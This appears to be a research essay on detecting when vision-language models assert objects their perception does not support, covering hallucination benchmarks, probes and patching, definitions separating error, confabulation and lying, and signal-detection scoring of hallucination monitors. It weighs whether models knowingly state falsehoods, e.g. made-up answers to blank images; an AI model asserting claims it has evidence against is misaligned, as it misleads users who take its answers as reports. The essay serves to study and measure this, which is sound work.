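# Detecting when a vision-language model asserts what its own perception does not support

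## What it means for a model to see one thing and say another

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. One of the oldest known faults of these models is object hallucination, in which the model states that an object is in an image when it is not. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" more broadly, for any text that conflicts with the image or with established knowledge of the world. Object hallucination is the easiest kind to score, because it only requires checking whether the object is in the image.

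*reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which LLaVA-1.5-7B (an open model from 2023) was asked "Is there a lamp in this image?" about 39 photographs without a lamp. It answered yes all 39 times, although its internal activations ranked the word "lamp" well below the names of things that were in the pictures. It also answered yes all 39 times when the lamp was there.

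The lamp experiment supports the claim that a researcher can read evidence about the lamp from the model's activations. It does not support the further claims that the model uses this evidence when it answers, or that it knowingly speaks against it. Saying that the model knew there was no lamp and said otherwise combines all three claims, and people often quote results of this kind as if they supported all of them.

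### From pixels to a word

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5 processes an image. The model crops the picture to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. CLIP, a vision encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small adapter network converts these vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The resulting 576 image tokens take up positions in the prompt, normally followed by the question's tokens. The language model, which has more than 95% of the parameters, processes the whole sequence.

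It does so in layers. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^l$, and each layer changes it by addition:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $a_i^l$ is what the attention mechanism brings in from other positions, and $f_i^l$ comes from a further small network that works on each position separately. A mask stops every position from drawing on later ones, so when the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the image tokens cannot contain anything from the question. (In the lamp experiment the question came first, so the word "lamp" could leak into them.) After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position $n$ by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, $z_v$ for each word $v$ in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

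$$z = W_U h_n^L, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The "yes" in the lamp case is the word with the highest logit at that position. The model's design has no separate steps for determining whether a lamp is there and choosing what to report, though training could in principle produce them.

Neo and colleagues also tested which image tokens hold an object's information. They overwrote the tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 on average, with an average token. The object then disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had named it, compared with 2% when they overwrote 40 random tokens. Blocking the last position from attending to the object's tokens did the most damage in the middle-to-late layers. So an object's information stays roughly in the tokens for its part of the image, and the last position collects it fairly late. They had kept only images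 where the model stopped naming the object once noise covered it. This excluded hallucinations by design, so the result describes only cases where the model's answer depended on seeing the object.

Newer models mostly keep the same design and change the numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 tokens. A thin or small object can fade during the averaging, before the language model receives any tokens.

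### Counting objects that are not there

Two measures from the early years of the field are still in use. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which works on captions. A script searches each caption for 80 kinds of object, with a list of synonyms, and compares the hits with what human annotators marked or mentioned in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The score comes per object and per caption:

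$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The captioning networks of 2018 put a false object into between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions on the standard test split.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. When Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the share of LLaVA's captions with a false object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. They proposed POPE instead, which asks the model questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The absent objects come from three lists: random objects, objects common in the dataset, and objects that often occur with those in the image (the "adversarial"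 list). Their main test used 500 images with six questions each.

The first version of LLaVA answered yes to between 95% and 99% of these questions, and its accuracy was 54.4% on the random list and 50.8% on the adversarial one, where guessing gives 50%. The lamp result therefore repeats a known failure in this family of models. POPE's main metric, the F1 score, obscures the problem, because LLaVA's 68.7 looks respectable until it is compared with the 66.7 that a model gets by always answering yes. InstructBLIP, the best model of that round, fell from 88.7% accuracy on random objects to 74.4% on adversarial ones, as one would expect if it partly infers objects from what they usually appear with.

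Researchers still use both POPE and CHAIR to measure object hallucination. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE questions on 1,500 images, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) found that 28.2% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 asserted in its captions were not in the image, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for four newer open models.

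The fault returns in harder cases, even in current commercial systems. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed one essential part from each of 452 photographed objects (a bicycle's handlebar, a kettle's spout) and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" on 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 47% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 70%. On the originals, they were right 94% to 100% of the time. Human annotators scored 98% on the edited photographs, but this figure is slightly inflated because photographs that misled most of the annotators were re-edited.

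### Reading hidden states and swapping them

Neither POPE nor CHAIR looks inside the model. Three techniques do, and most of the evidence about seeing and saying rests on them.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. To build one for lamps, a researcher collects hidden states from many images with a lamp and many without, fits a set of weights $w$ so that the weighted sum $w^\top h$ is higher for the lamp images, and tests the weights on images held back from training. A successful test shows that the hidden states carry information that separates the two groups, but not which information. Luo and colleagues trained a probe to tell edited photographs from originals in one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, but they point out that it may have picked up traces of the editing software rather than the part missing from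 the edited photographs.

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies a middle layer's hidden state by $W_U$, the same matrix the model applies at the end, to show which words the model would favour if that layer were the last. This shows the answer as it forms at the answer position, and gives something like a label for the patch at an image token. In LLaVA 1.5, Neo and colleagues found that 23.7% of the positions covering an object yielded its correct name in the best layer for that image; in the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. Because most positions covering a clearly visible object do not yield its name, the name's absence is weak evidence that the model missed the object.

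Activation patching intervenes on hidden states instead of only reading them. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the effect by how far the logit gap between the right and wrong answers recovers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a simple example using a vision network that counts shapes. The network counted one object in an altered image. Copying in the hidden state of a single rectangle from the original image, which had three objects, raised the count to two, but only at layers 7 and 8, and never to three. Probes decoded the count inaccurately from those same middle-layer states. A state can thus change the answer without containing a readable version of it, and the reverse also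 happens.

### How a false claim can arise

Sometimes a model makes a claim about an image without having received the relevant visual evidence. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the extreme case, in which models give confident and often correct answers to questions about an image that nobody has supplied. Less extreme cases include claims about objects too small for the encoder to detect. Because the model never saw what it describes, these are not cases of seeing one thing and saying another.

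In other cases, the model takes in the visual evidence but expectation outweighs it, which is a prior override. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a model that captioned a picture of a plate with no fork "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". They compared such errors with the predictions of two other models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. The fork fitted the words-only model's predictions better. Captioning models that hallucinated more also tended to make errors that fitted the words-only model's predictions. The expectation can also come from the user. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but increasingly went along with the prompt as the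 count rose. It is reasonable for any observer to rely on context when the evidence gets harder to read, so an override is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

How many errors are of this sort? Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to estimate the share $\mu$ of a model's errors in which the evidence for the right answer was encoded but not successfully used. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects and ran a probe $M$ on the wrong answers, with $M=1$ where it found evidence for the true one. Because probes miss things and also find things that are not there, they derived bounds. The lower one is

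$$\mu \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{P(M(X)=0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M(X_-)=0 \mid \text{error})}$$

where $X_-$ is the same image with the relevant object blurred or partly covered. The reasoning is that the probe should come up empty at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when it is merely dimmed. The blurred images therefore give a cautious estimate of how often the probe correctly finds nothing, and dividing by it gives the largest share of errors that missing evidence could explain. The estimates were 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

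These numbers are high, but the probe receives a human-drawn box marking the object and a list of possible colours or materials, whereas the model has to find the object by itself. "Encoded" here therefore means that a probe can recover the information if it is given the object's location. An absent object has no box. A low score for "lamp" at every image token shows a lack of evidence for a lamp, but it does not show that the model represents "there is no lamp".

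The mix of error types also varies between models. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorted 200 POPE errors from each of several models. It classed 74% of the errors from LLaVA, which tends to answer yes, as cases where the model encoded the right answer but did not give it. Qwen tends to answer no, and 79% of its errors were classed as prior overrides.

A third possibility is that the model detects the conflict and asserts the claim anyway. *To See or To Please* (2026) comes closest to an example. It gave models a blank image, and some made up an answer. A probe on the hidden states distinguished blank from real images with at least 99% balanced accuracy in all nine models tested. The paper's "deliberately narrow" conclusion is that failure to detect the blank does not explain the made-up answers. It did not test whether the signal found by the probe affects which answer the model gives.

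Finally, someone may have asked or trained the model to deceive. Here the falsehood at least serves a goal, and researchers have built probes for this case in text-only models.

### Error, confabulation, lie

A lie is usually defined as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to be believed. Philosophers disagree about whether the intent to be believed is necessary, but nearly all agree that the speaker must assert something and believe it to be false. Confabulation is a false statement made without awareness that it is false or unsupported. A perceptual error is a misreading of the image, reported sincerely.

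Many who write about AI leave intent out of their definitions of deception because they cannot verify it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own, and the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief in a way that benefits the signaller. They exclude hallucination on the ground that the model gains nothing from it. Their definition doesn't require intent, but it still depends on what the signaller believes, so the hard question of what a model believes when it hallucinates remains.

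| | Must the statement be false? | Must the speaker believe otherwise? | What else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | yes | no | a misreading of the image |
| Confabulation | yes | no | no awareness that support is missing |
| Lie | no | yes | an assertion, made in order to be believed |
| Deception as in *AI Deception* | no | yes | a benefit to the signaller |

On these definitions, an answer about a missing image is confabulation, and so is reporting the fork beside the broccoli. Misreading a colour because the encoder blurred it is a perceptual error. The made-up answer to a blank image could be a lie, but only if the state the probe reads amounts to a belief. A model told to misdescribe a picture does not lie to the user who gave the instruction, because that user is not meant to believe the description.

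A model can mention an object without asserting that it is present. Hsu and colleagues give the example of "a bench for people to sit on", which doesn't claim that any people are there. CHAIR counted about half of such mentions in their collection as hallucinations. Yes/no tests have a related weakness, because they don't let the model decline to answer, and a forced guess is hardly an assertion.

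The word "confabulation" comes from neurology. Patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder usually linked to heavy drinking and vitamin deficiency, may describe in detail a trip they never took, and they believe what they say. In the rarer Anton syndrome, people whose visual cortex no longer works deny that they are blind and describe the room in front of them. Clinicians do not call these patients liars, because the patients cannot tell that their accounts lack support. The comparison with models is loose, since nobody has shown that a VLM has an awareness that could be missing, but it illustrates the difference between information that exists somewhere in a system and information available to the part that generates language.

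### Why output and probe can disagree without a lie

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined whether a model can be said to lie when its answer is wrong but a probe's answer is right. They tested two text-only language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model and a linear probe on its last layer gave to the correct answer, and classed each probability as low, middling or high.

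In the resulting grid, only the cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong look like deception. Liu and colleagues use "confabulation" for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain, and "heterogeneity" for cases where the probe and the model do well on different questions. Most disagreements were of these two kinds. Mixing the probe's probabilities with the model's beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which could not happen if the probe already captured all of the model's knowledge.

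Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When the probe gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was right about 70% of the time. The model's own probabilities were far off on two of the three question sets. The probe was better calibrated because it had trained on thousands of labelled examples in the test's format, and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL the same kind of training, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two of the sets and lost by 1.7 on the third.

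Only CREAK, a collection of true and false statements, produced a noticeable number of deception-like cases. The models' direct answers on CREAK were also close to chance, at 51.1% and 50.4%, while the probe on GPT-J reached 71.0%. A fixed bias towards one answer would produce both results without any concealment. LLaVA shows the same pattern on POPE, where it almost always answers yes and scores near chance. Liu and colleagues treat a confident disagreement between probe and answer as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Their models are old, small and text-only, so the proportions may not carry over to current VLMs, but the alternative explanations still apply.

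### Whether honesty is the right frame

The best argument for treating this as a problem of honesty is that some models can use the visual evidence when the question changes. The LLaVA model in the opening example picks correctly almost every time when asked to choose between a lamp and a dog. Sharper vision would not fix a system that answers correctly in one format and falsely in another about the same picture. Users also take an unqualified "yes" as a report of what the picture shows. We can expect a model to claim only what its evidence supports without assuming that it has intentions. Engineers can test for honesty in this weaker sense and perhaps train models to have it.

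The first objection is that information can be decodable from a model's hidden states without the model believing it. The image file also contains the information that there is no lamp, and a good enough classifier will extract it, but nobody thinks that the file believes anything. Hidden states are better candidates for belief than pixels only to the extent that the model acts on them consistently. Some models do fairly well by that standard. Li and colleagues found that InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects whose presence it denied. LLaVA does badly in the lamp example, because its "yes" contradicts its own choice of the dog.

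The framing can also lead people to choose the wrong remedy. *AI Deception* recommends better data and architectures for hallucination, and adversarial testing and governance for deception. Treating a yes-bias as deception would mean using adversarial testing and governance on a form of hallucination.

The model said yes to the lamp question whether or not there was a lamp. Because the answers did not vary with the picture, they carry no information about it, and it is odd to describe them as denials of what the model saw. It looks more like the model's threshold for saying yes was so low that every picture passed. With that threshold, a model that saw the pictures clearly would give the same 39 answers as one that could not see them at all.

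## How psychophysics scores a monitoring signal

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people report about them. For about seven decades, its researchers have used signal detection theory to distinguish poor eyesight from a low threshold for saying yes. The same arithmetic applies to a person listening for a faint tone and to a vision-language model deciding whether a photograph shows a lamp. A later extension covers judgements about whether the answer just given was right, so it can also score a mismatch signal, which is meant to pick out wrong answers.

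### Sensitivity and criterion

If an object is present, a yes counts as a hit and a no as a miss. If it is absent, a yes is a false alarm, which here means an object hallucination, and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate $H$ is the share of present objects that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of absent objects that get one.

The theory assumes that each picture gives the observer a single number $x$, the amount of evidence that the object is there. Because of noise, $x$ varies from picture to picture along a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the curve for present objects sits further to the right. The observer says yes whenever $x$ exceeds a criterion $c$. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, put zero midway between the two curves and measure in standard deviations, so that the curves have their centres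 at $+d'/2$ and $-d'/2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the rates are

$$H = 1-\Phi\!\left(c-\tfrac{d'}{2}\right), \qquad F = 1-\Phi\!\left(c+\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)$$

Applying $z$, the inverse of $\Phi$, turns these into $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(F) = -d'/2 - c$. Subtracting one from the other leaves only $d'$, and adding them leaves only $c$:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

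$d'$ is the distance between the two curves, and a negative $c$ means a bias towards answering yes. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two photographs show the same individual animal, equates a $d'$ of 1 with 69% accuracy, 2 with 84% and 3 with 93%. These figures hold for an unbiased observer.

Accuracy can be badly misleading when a model leans strongly toward one answer. Suppose a model says yes to 99.5% of present objects and 90.5% of absent ones. It gets 54.5% of a balanced test right, hardly better than guessing. These rates match the first LLaVA's accuracy and share of yes answers on POPE's random list. But the model's $d'$ is 1.27, and a model with the same $d'$ and a criterion of zero would score 74%.

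*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) concludes that a model may hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because its criterion is too liberal. The criterion can also change while the model's knowledge stays the same. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering changed how much evidence a building-damage model required before it issued a red rating. A lower criterion raises both hits and false alarms, and ordinary classification scores cannot distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has become more willing to give a red rating.

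In the lamp test from the previous section, LLaVA answered yes for all 39 pictures of each kind, so both rates are 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. The usual correction computes each rate as $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$, where $k$ is the number of yes answers out of $n$. Both rates then become 0.9875, which gives a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of −2.24. Neither number is very reliable. If LLaVA had answered yes for all of 390 pictures of each kind, the same formula would have given a $c$ of about −3.0.

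To measure sensitivity, a researcher must make the answers vary, for instance by making the objects easier or harder to see. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) adapts this method to language models, using questions that each have an evidence score. How steeply the share of yes answers rises with the score stands in for $d'$, and the score above which yes becomes the more common answer stands in for $c$.

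### Judging the answer instead of the picture

Psychologists call the original task type 1 and the judgement of one's own answer type 2. In the simplest type-2 task, a person answers and then reports high or low confidence. The type-2 hit rate is the share of correct answers given with high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. A mismatch signal can be scored the same way if a raised flag counts as low confidence.

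Most confidence scales have more than two levels, and each level can serve as the cut-off between high and low confidence. Each cut-off yields a pair of rates, and plotting these pairs gives the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve, often written AUROC2, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

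The $d'$ formula assumes that the evidence follows two equal bell curves, and this assumption fails for the type-2 rates. If the evidence for present and absent objects follows two such curves, the evidence behind correct yes answers and the evidence behind wrong ones each follow a bell curve cut off at the criterion, as Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, add that in simulations a "type-2 $d'$" computed with this formula changes when an observer simply reports high confidence more readily.

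The measure is still in use. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, score models with it and use AUROC2 as a check. It is less crude than counting how often a model's self-assessment agrees with the outcome. As Park and colleagues point out, a model that gets 90% of questions right and always claims to know the answer reaches 90% agreement without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

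AUROC2 does not assume normal distributions, and a general tendency to sound sure or unsure does not affect it. But it depends on how well the observer does the original task. Someone who guesses gets half the answers right by luck, and introspection cannot separate those answers from the wrong ones. As $d'$ rises, correct answers increasingly rest on strong evidence while wrong ones stay near the criterion, so the two become easier to tell apart. Under the equal-variance model with a neutral criterion, an ideal monitor of the answer's own evidence reaches an area of 0.66 when $d'$ is 1 and 0.80 when $d'$ is 2, even though the monitor is equally good in both cases.

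Moving the criterion also changes AUROC2. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) found that AUROC2 followed $d'$ closely across three language models and three tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9. One hallucination detector may therefore have a higher AUROC2 than another only because it ran on a model with better perception.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The common version of this measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. Model A states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Model B states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time. A's calibration error is zero and B's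 is 0.16, even though only B's stated confidence shows which answers are wrong.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, does slightly better here, with 0.074 for B and 0.090 for A (lower is better). Fleming and Lau split it into the variance of the outcomes, plus miscalibration, minus resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The variance of the outcomes depends only on accuracy, so a model can improve its Brier score by getting better at the task while its self-knowledge stays the same.

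### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure that takes the original task into account. It rests on the fact that $d'$ and $c$ already fix how well an ideal observer could monitor its own answers. Suppose the observer reports high confidence in a yes whenever $x$ exceeds a second, stricter criterion $c_2$. The type-2 rates for yes answers are then

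$$H_2 = \frac{1-\Phi(c_2-d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c-d'/2)}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{1-\Phi(c_2+d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c+d'/2)}$$

Each denominator is the share of pictures that got a yes, and each numerator is the share that got a confident yes. Varying $c_2$ traces a single curve for each pair of $d'$ and $c$.

The fitting procedure works in reverse, using the observed confidence ratings to find meta-$d'$, the value of $d'$ at which an ideal observer would have produced them. It holds the relative criterion $c/d'$ fixed so that the cut between yes and no falls at a comparable place between the curves. The M-ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by the real $d'$.

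An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as the evidence behind the answers allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence when confidence is judged. In one of Maniscalco and Lau's simulations, the observer had a $d'$ of 2 and rated confidence from a copy of the evidence with added noise as large as the noise already there. Meta-$d'$ fell to 1.07, roughly half of $d'$.

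They stress that the measure describes performance without explaining it. Noise in the copied evidence and a confidence threshold that varies from one question to the next both lower meta-$d'$. The M-ratio, meta-$d'/d'$, also becomes erratic when $d'$ is small and is undefined when $d'$ is zero, as it is for the model that says yes to every lamp question.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on real data and found all of them valid and most about equally precise, though the ratio measures still varied slightly with task difficulty. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a 2021 analysis of data from 6,912 people, concluded that no existing measure was independent of performance on the original task. Servajean and Servajean cite Rahnev's view that the M-ratio remains a good default. That seems fair, provided that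 nobody relies heavily on a small difference in M-ratio between two models whose $d'$ values are far apart.

### A worked example

Take 500 questions about objects that are in the picture and 500 about objects that are not. A model says yes to 450 of the present objects and 150 of the absent ones, so $H = 0.90$ and $F = 0.30$. Since $z(0.90) = 1.28$ and $z(0.30) = -0.52$,

$$d' = 1.28+0.52 \approx 1.81, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.28-0.52) \approx -0.38$$

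The model's perception is fairly accurate, and its answers are biased towards yes. Suppose a mismatch signal, read from the model's activations, flags 60% of the false yes answers and 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False yes (object absent) | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| True yes (object present) | 45 | 405 | 450 |

For comparison, imagine an ideal monitor with access only to $x$, the evidence that decided the answer. The best it can do is to flag the yes answers with the weakest evidence, those between $c$ and some cut-off $k$. To catch 60% of the false ones it has to leave 40% of them above $k$, which is 0.12 of all absent objects:

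$$1-\Phi(k+0.903) = 0.12 \;\Rightarrow\; k \approx 0.27$$

A share of $1-\Phi(0.27-0.903) \approx 0.736$ of the present objects also lies above $k$. The ideal monitor wrongly flags the remaining yes answers about present objects, a share of $0.900-0.736 = 0.164$. That is 18% of the true yes answers, or 82 of the 450, compared with 45 for the mismatch signal. If its wrong flags were limited to 10%, the ideal monitor would catch only 41% of the false answers.

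Fitting meta-$d'$ to these yes answers gives about 2.36 and an M-ratio of 1.31. An observer whose answers used all the information in the mismatch signal would have had a $d'$ of 2.36 instead of 1.81. Under the fitted model's assumptions, the signal therefore contains information about the object that the answer left unused. Detecting this unused information is the main reason to calculate an M-ratio for a hallucination detector, because an AUROC cannot show it. The flag in the example has an AUROC of only 0.75 because it has a single cut-off, while the graded ideal monitor has 0.80, so a reader comparing only AUROCs would wrongly choose the monitor.

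The surplus must also be too large for sampling error to explain easily. With 1,000 independent questions, the gap between 18% and 10% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though it would be a plausible one with only 200 questions. Benchmarks with several questions per picture have fewer independent cases than questions.

### Presence and absence are not mirror images

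The evidence probably varies more for present objects than for absent ones, although the calculation assumed equal variation. A lamp can fill the frame or stand half hidden in a corner, which adds variation to the noise that affects every picture. An absent lamp has no size or position to add such variation. An observer also has to infer an absence from a search that found nothing, since no particular place in the picture shows it.

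Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer for whom the curve for absent objects was only 0.7 times as wide as the one for present objects. Confidence came from the same evidence as the answers, with nothing added and nothing lost, so the true efficiency was perfect. They then analysed the data as if the curves were equally wide:

| Fit | meta-d′ | M-ratio (with d′ = 1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 1.47 | 0.86 |
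| "Absent" answers only | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| "Present" answers only | 2.40 | 1.41 |

The yes answers show a bigger surplus than the worked example, but this surplus is entirely an artefact. Yes answers include the long right-hand tail of the wide curve, where hardly any objects are absent, so the correct yes answers are easy to recognise.

The same correction changes the worked example a good deal. Suppose $H$ stays at 0.90 and $F$ at 0.30, but the absent curve is 0.7 times as wide as the present one. To catch 60% of the false yes answers, the ideal monitor has to flag about 12% of the true yes answers instead of 18%. At 0.6 times the width, it has to flag fewer than 10%, which eliminates the surplus.

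Fitting both answers jointly would not solve the problem, because it would average a good monitor for yes answers with a poor one for no answers. Flags on yes answers concern hallucinated objects, while flags on no answers concern overlooked ones. A detector of hallucinated objects therefore needs its own fit on the yes answers, along with some evidence about the widths of the curves.

The standard evidence for unequal widths is the type-1 ROC curve plotted in $z$ units. For bell curves, it is a straight line whose slope equals the width of the absent curve divided by that of the present one. Drawing it requires several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates at the same sensitivity, and researchers often derive the extra pairs from confidence ratings. Maniscalco and Lau show that a line built this way cannot distinguish unequal evidence from unequal self-monitoring. They simulated an observer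 with equally wide curves and noisy confidence in "absent" answers only, and an analysis that allowed unequal widths estimated the ratio at 0.75 instead of 1. Unequal evidence can likewise be mistaken for unequal self-monitoring.

Shifting the criterion directly is cleaner. Human subjects shift theirs when experimenters change the payoffs or tell them that targets will be rare. Servajean and Servajean told language models that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and in most conditions the criterion moved away from that answer, as expected. In a few conditions $d'$ also moved, which makes the method unsound there, so anyone who uses it has to check that $d'$ stayed constant.

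A model's captions don't include statements like "no lamp" for the thousands of things they leave out, so there are no correct rejections to count and $d'$ can't be computed. The M-ratio, which is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, can't be computed either. Cacioli had the same problem with open-ended factual questions and dropped the M-ratio for them. If correct and wrong answers are used in place of present and absent objects, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is near 1 whatever the model does.

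Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes:

$$\text{meta-}I = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, not the hit rate. For the yes answers in the worked example, this comes to 22%, compared with 13% for the ideal monitor set to catch the same number of false answers. The measure works for captions and does not require bell curves. It has no built-in ceiling, so without a comparison such as the 13% from the equal-variance model, we could not tell whether 22% was more or less than the answer's own evidence would have allowed.

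### Other ways to beat the ideal monitor

Unequal variance isn't the only thing that can push an M-ratio above 1 without any hidden knowledge of the picture.

Random sampling can give a model's answers a lower $d'$ than a monitor that reads the model's evidence directly. Chat models commonly draw their next word at random in proportion to its probability, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 will sometimes say no. The answer still uses the evidence, but sampling adds noise that doesn't affect the monitor. Researchers can rule out this explanation by always taking the most probable word.

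Fleming and Lau also assume that task difficulty stays roughly constant, but the difficulty of benchmark questions varies widely. If a model often errs about forks and seldom about elephants, a monitor can flag every "yes" about a fork. It will beat an ideal monitor limited to $x$, even without receiving the picture. Such a monitor has information that the answer doesn't reflect, but that information is about the model's habits. Dividing the questions by object, so that forks are compared only with forks, removes most of this advantage.

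Servajean and Servajean also note that an observer may gather more information between answering and rating confidence, which raises meta-$d'$ above the supposed optimum. For example, people often realise they pressed the wrong button just after pressing it. Similarly, when a vision-language model is asked how sure it is, it runs through all its layers again with the image tokens still in the prompt and its own answer added, and may pick up something it missed.

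A surplus matters here because it challenges the assumption of a single evidence axis. The theory treats all the observer's evidence about the lamp as one number, $x$, which drives both the answer and the confidence. If a model holds several pieces of evidence and its answer draws on only some of them, no single $x$ exists, and a monitor that draws on the others can do better than the theory's ideal. An M-ratio above 1 supports this interpretation only to the extent that researchers have accounted for variance, noise, question mix and timing.

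### Spoken confidence, token probability, outside probe

The formulas take a list of answers, a list of scores and the correct answers, and they work the same way wherever the scores come from. Work on language models commonly uses three sources of scores, which support different conclusions.

Spoken confidence is the model's answer to a question about how sure it is. It comes closest to what human subjects do and is available for any model that can chat, but it is coarse. Cacioli cites Dai's (2026) finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on three round numbers, which leaves very few points for a type-2 ROC curve.

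Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. For questions about the model's own knowledge, Park and colleagues compute it as

$$D = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Applied to "Is there a lamp in this image?", the same formula gives a graded version of the answer. If the model always picks the more probable of the two words, it says yes exactly when $D$ exceeds 0.5, so $D$ ranks the yes answers by the same quantity that decided them. Its M-ratio should be near 1, and any departure reflects the shape of the evidence curves more than the quality of self-monitoring. This makes $D$ a rather uninformative measure of metacognition.

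$D$, the final score between yes and no, is still useful as a baseline. Researchers can find the cut-off on $D$ that catches 60% of the false yes answers and count how many true yes answers fall below it, instead of deriving an ideal monitor from bell curves. If a mismatch signal does better on the same answers, it carries information that $D$ lacks. This comparison does not assume equal variance. Sweeping a cut-off along $D$ also yields a type-1 ROC curve for a model that answers yes every time, so it can recover the sensitivity that the 39 lamp answers did not show.

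Servajean and Servajean point out that spoken confidence and token probability can disagree, but both can also be wrong together. Fleming and Lau describe a person who vividly hallucinates a target and reports high confidence. That confidence is a mistake when scored against the world, but it is a reasonable report of what the person experienced. Something similar could happen in a vision-language model, even without experience. If expectation overrides the image in the middle layers, the answer, its probability and the spoken confidence will all reflect the error.

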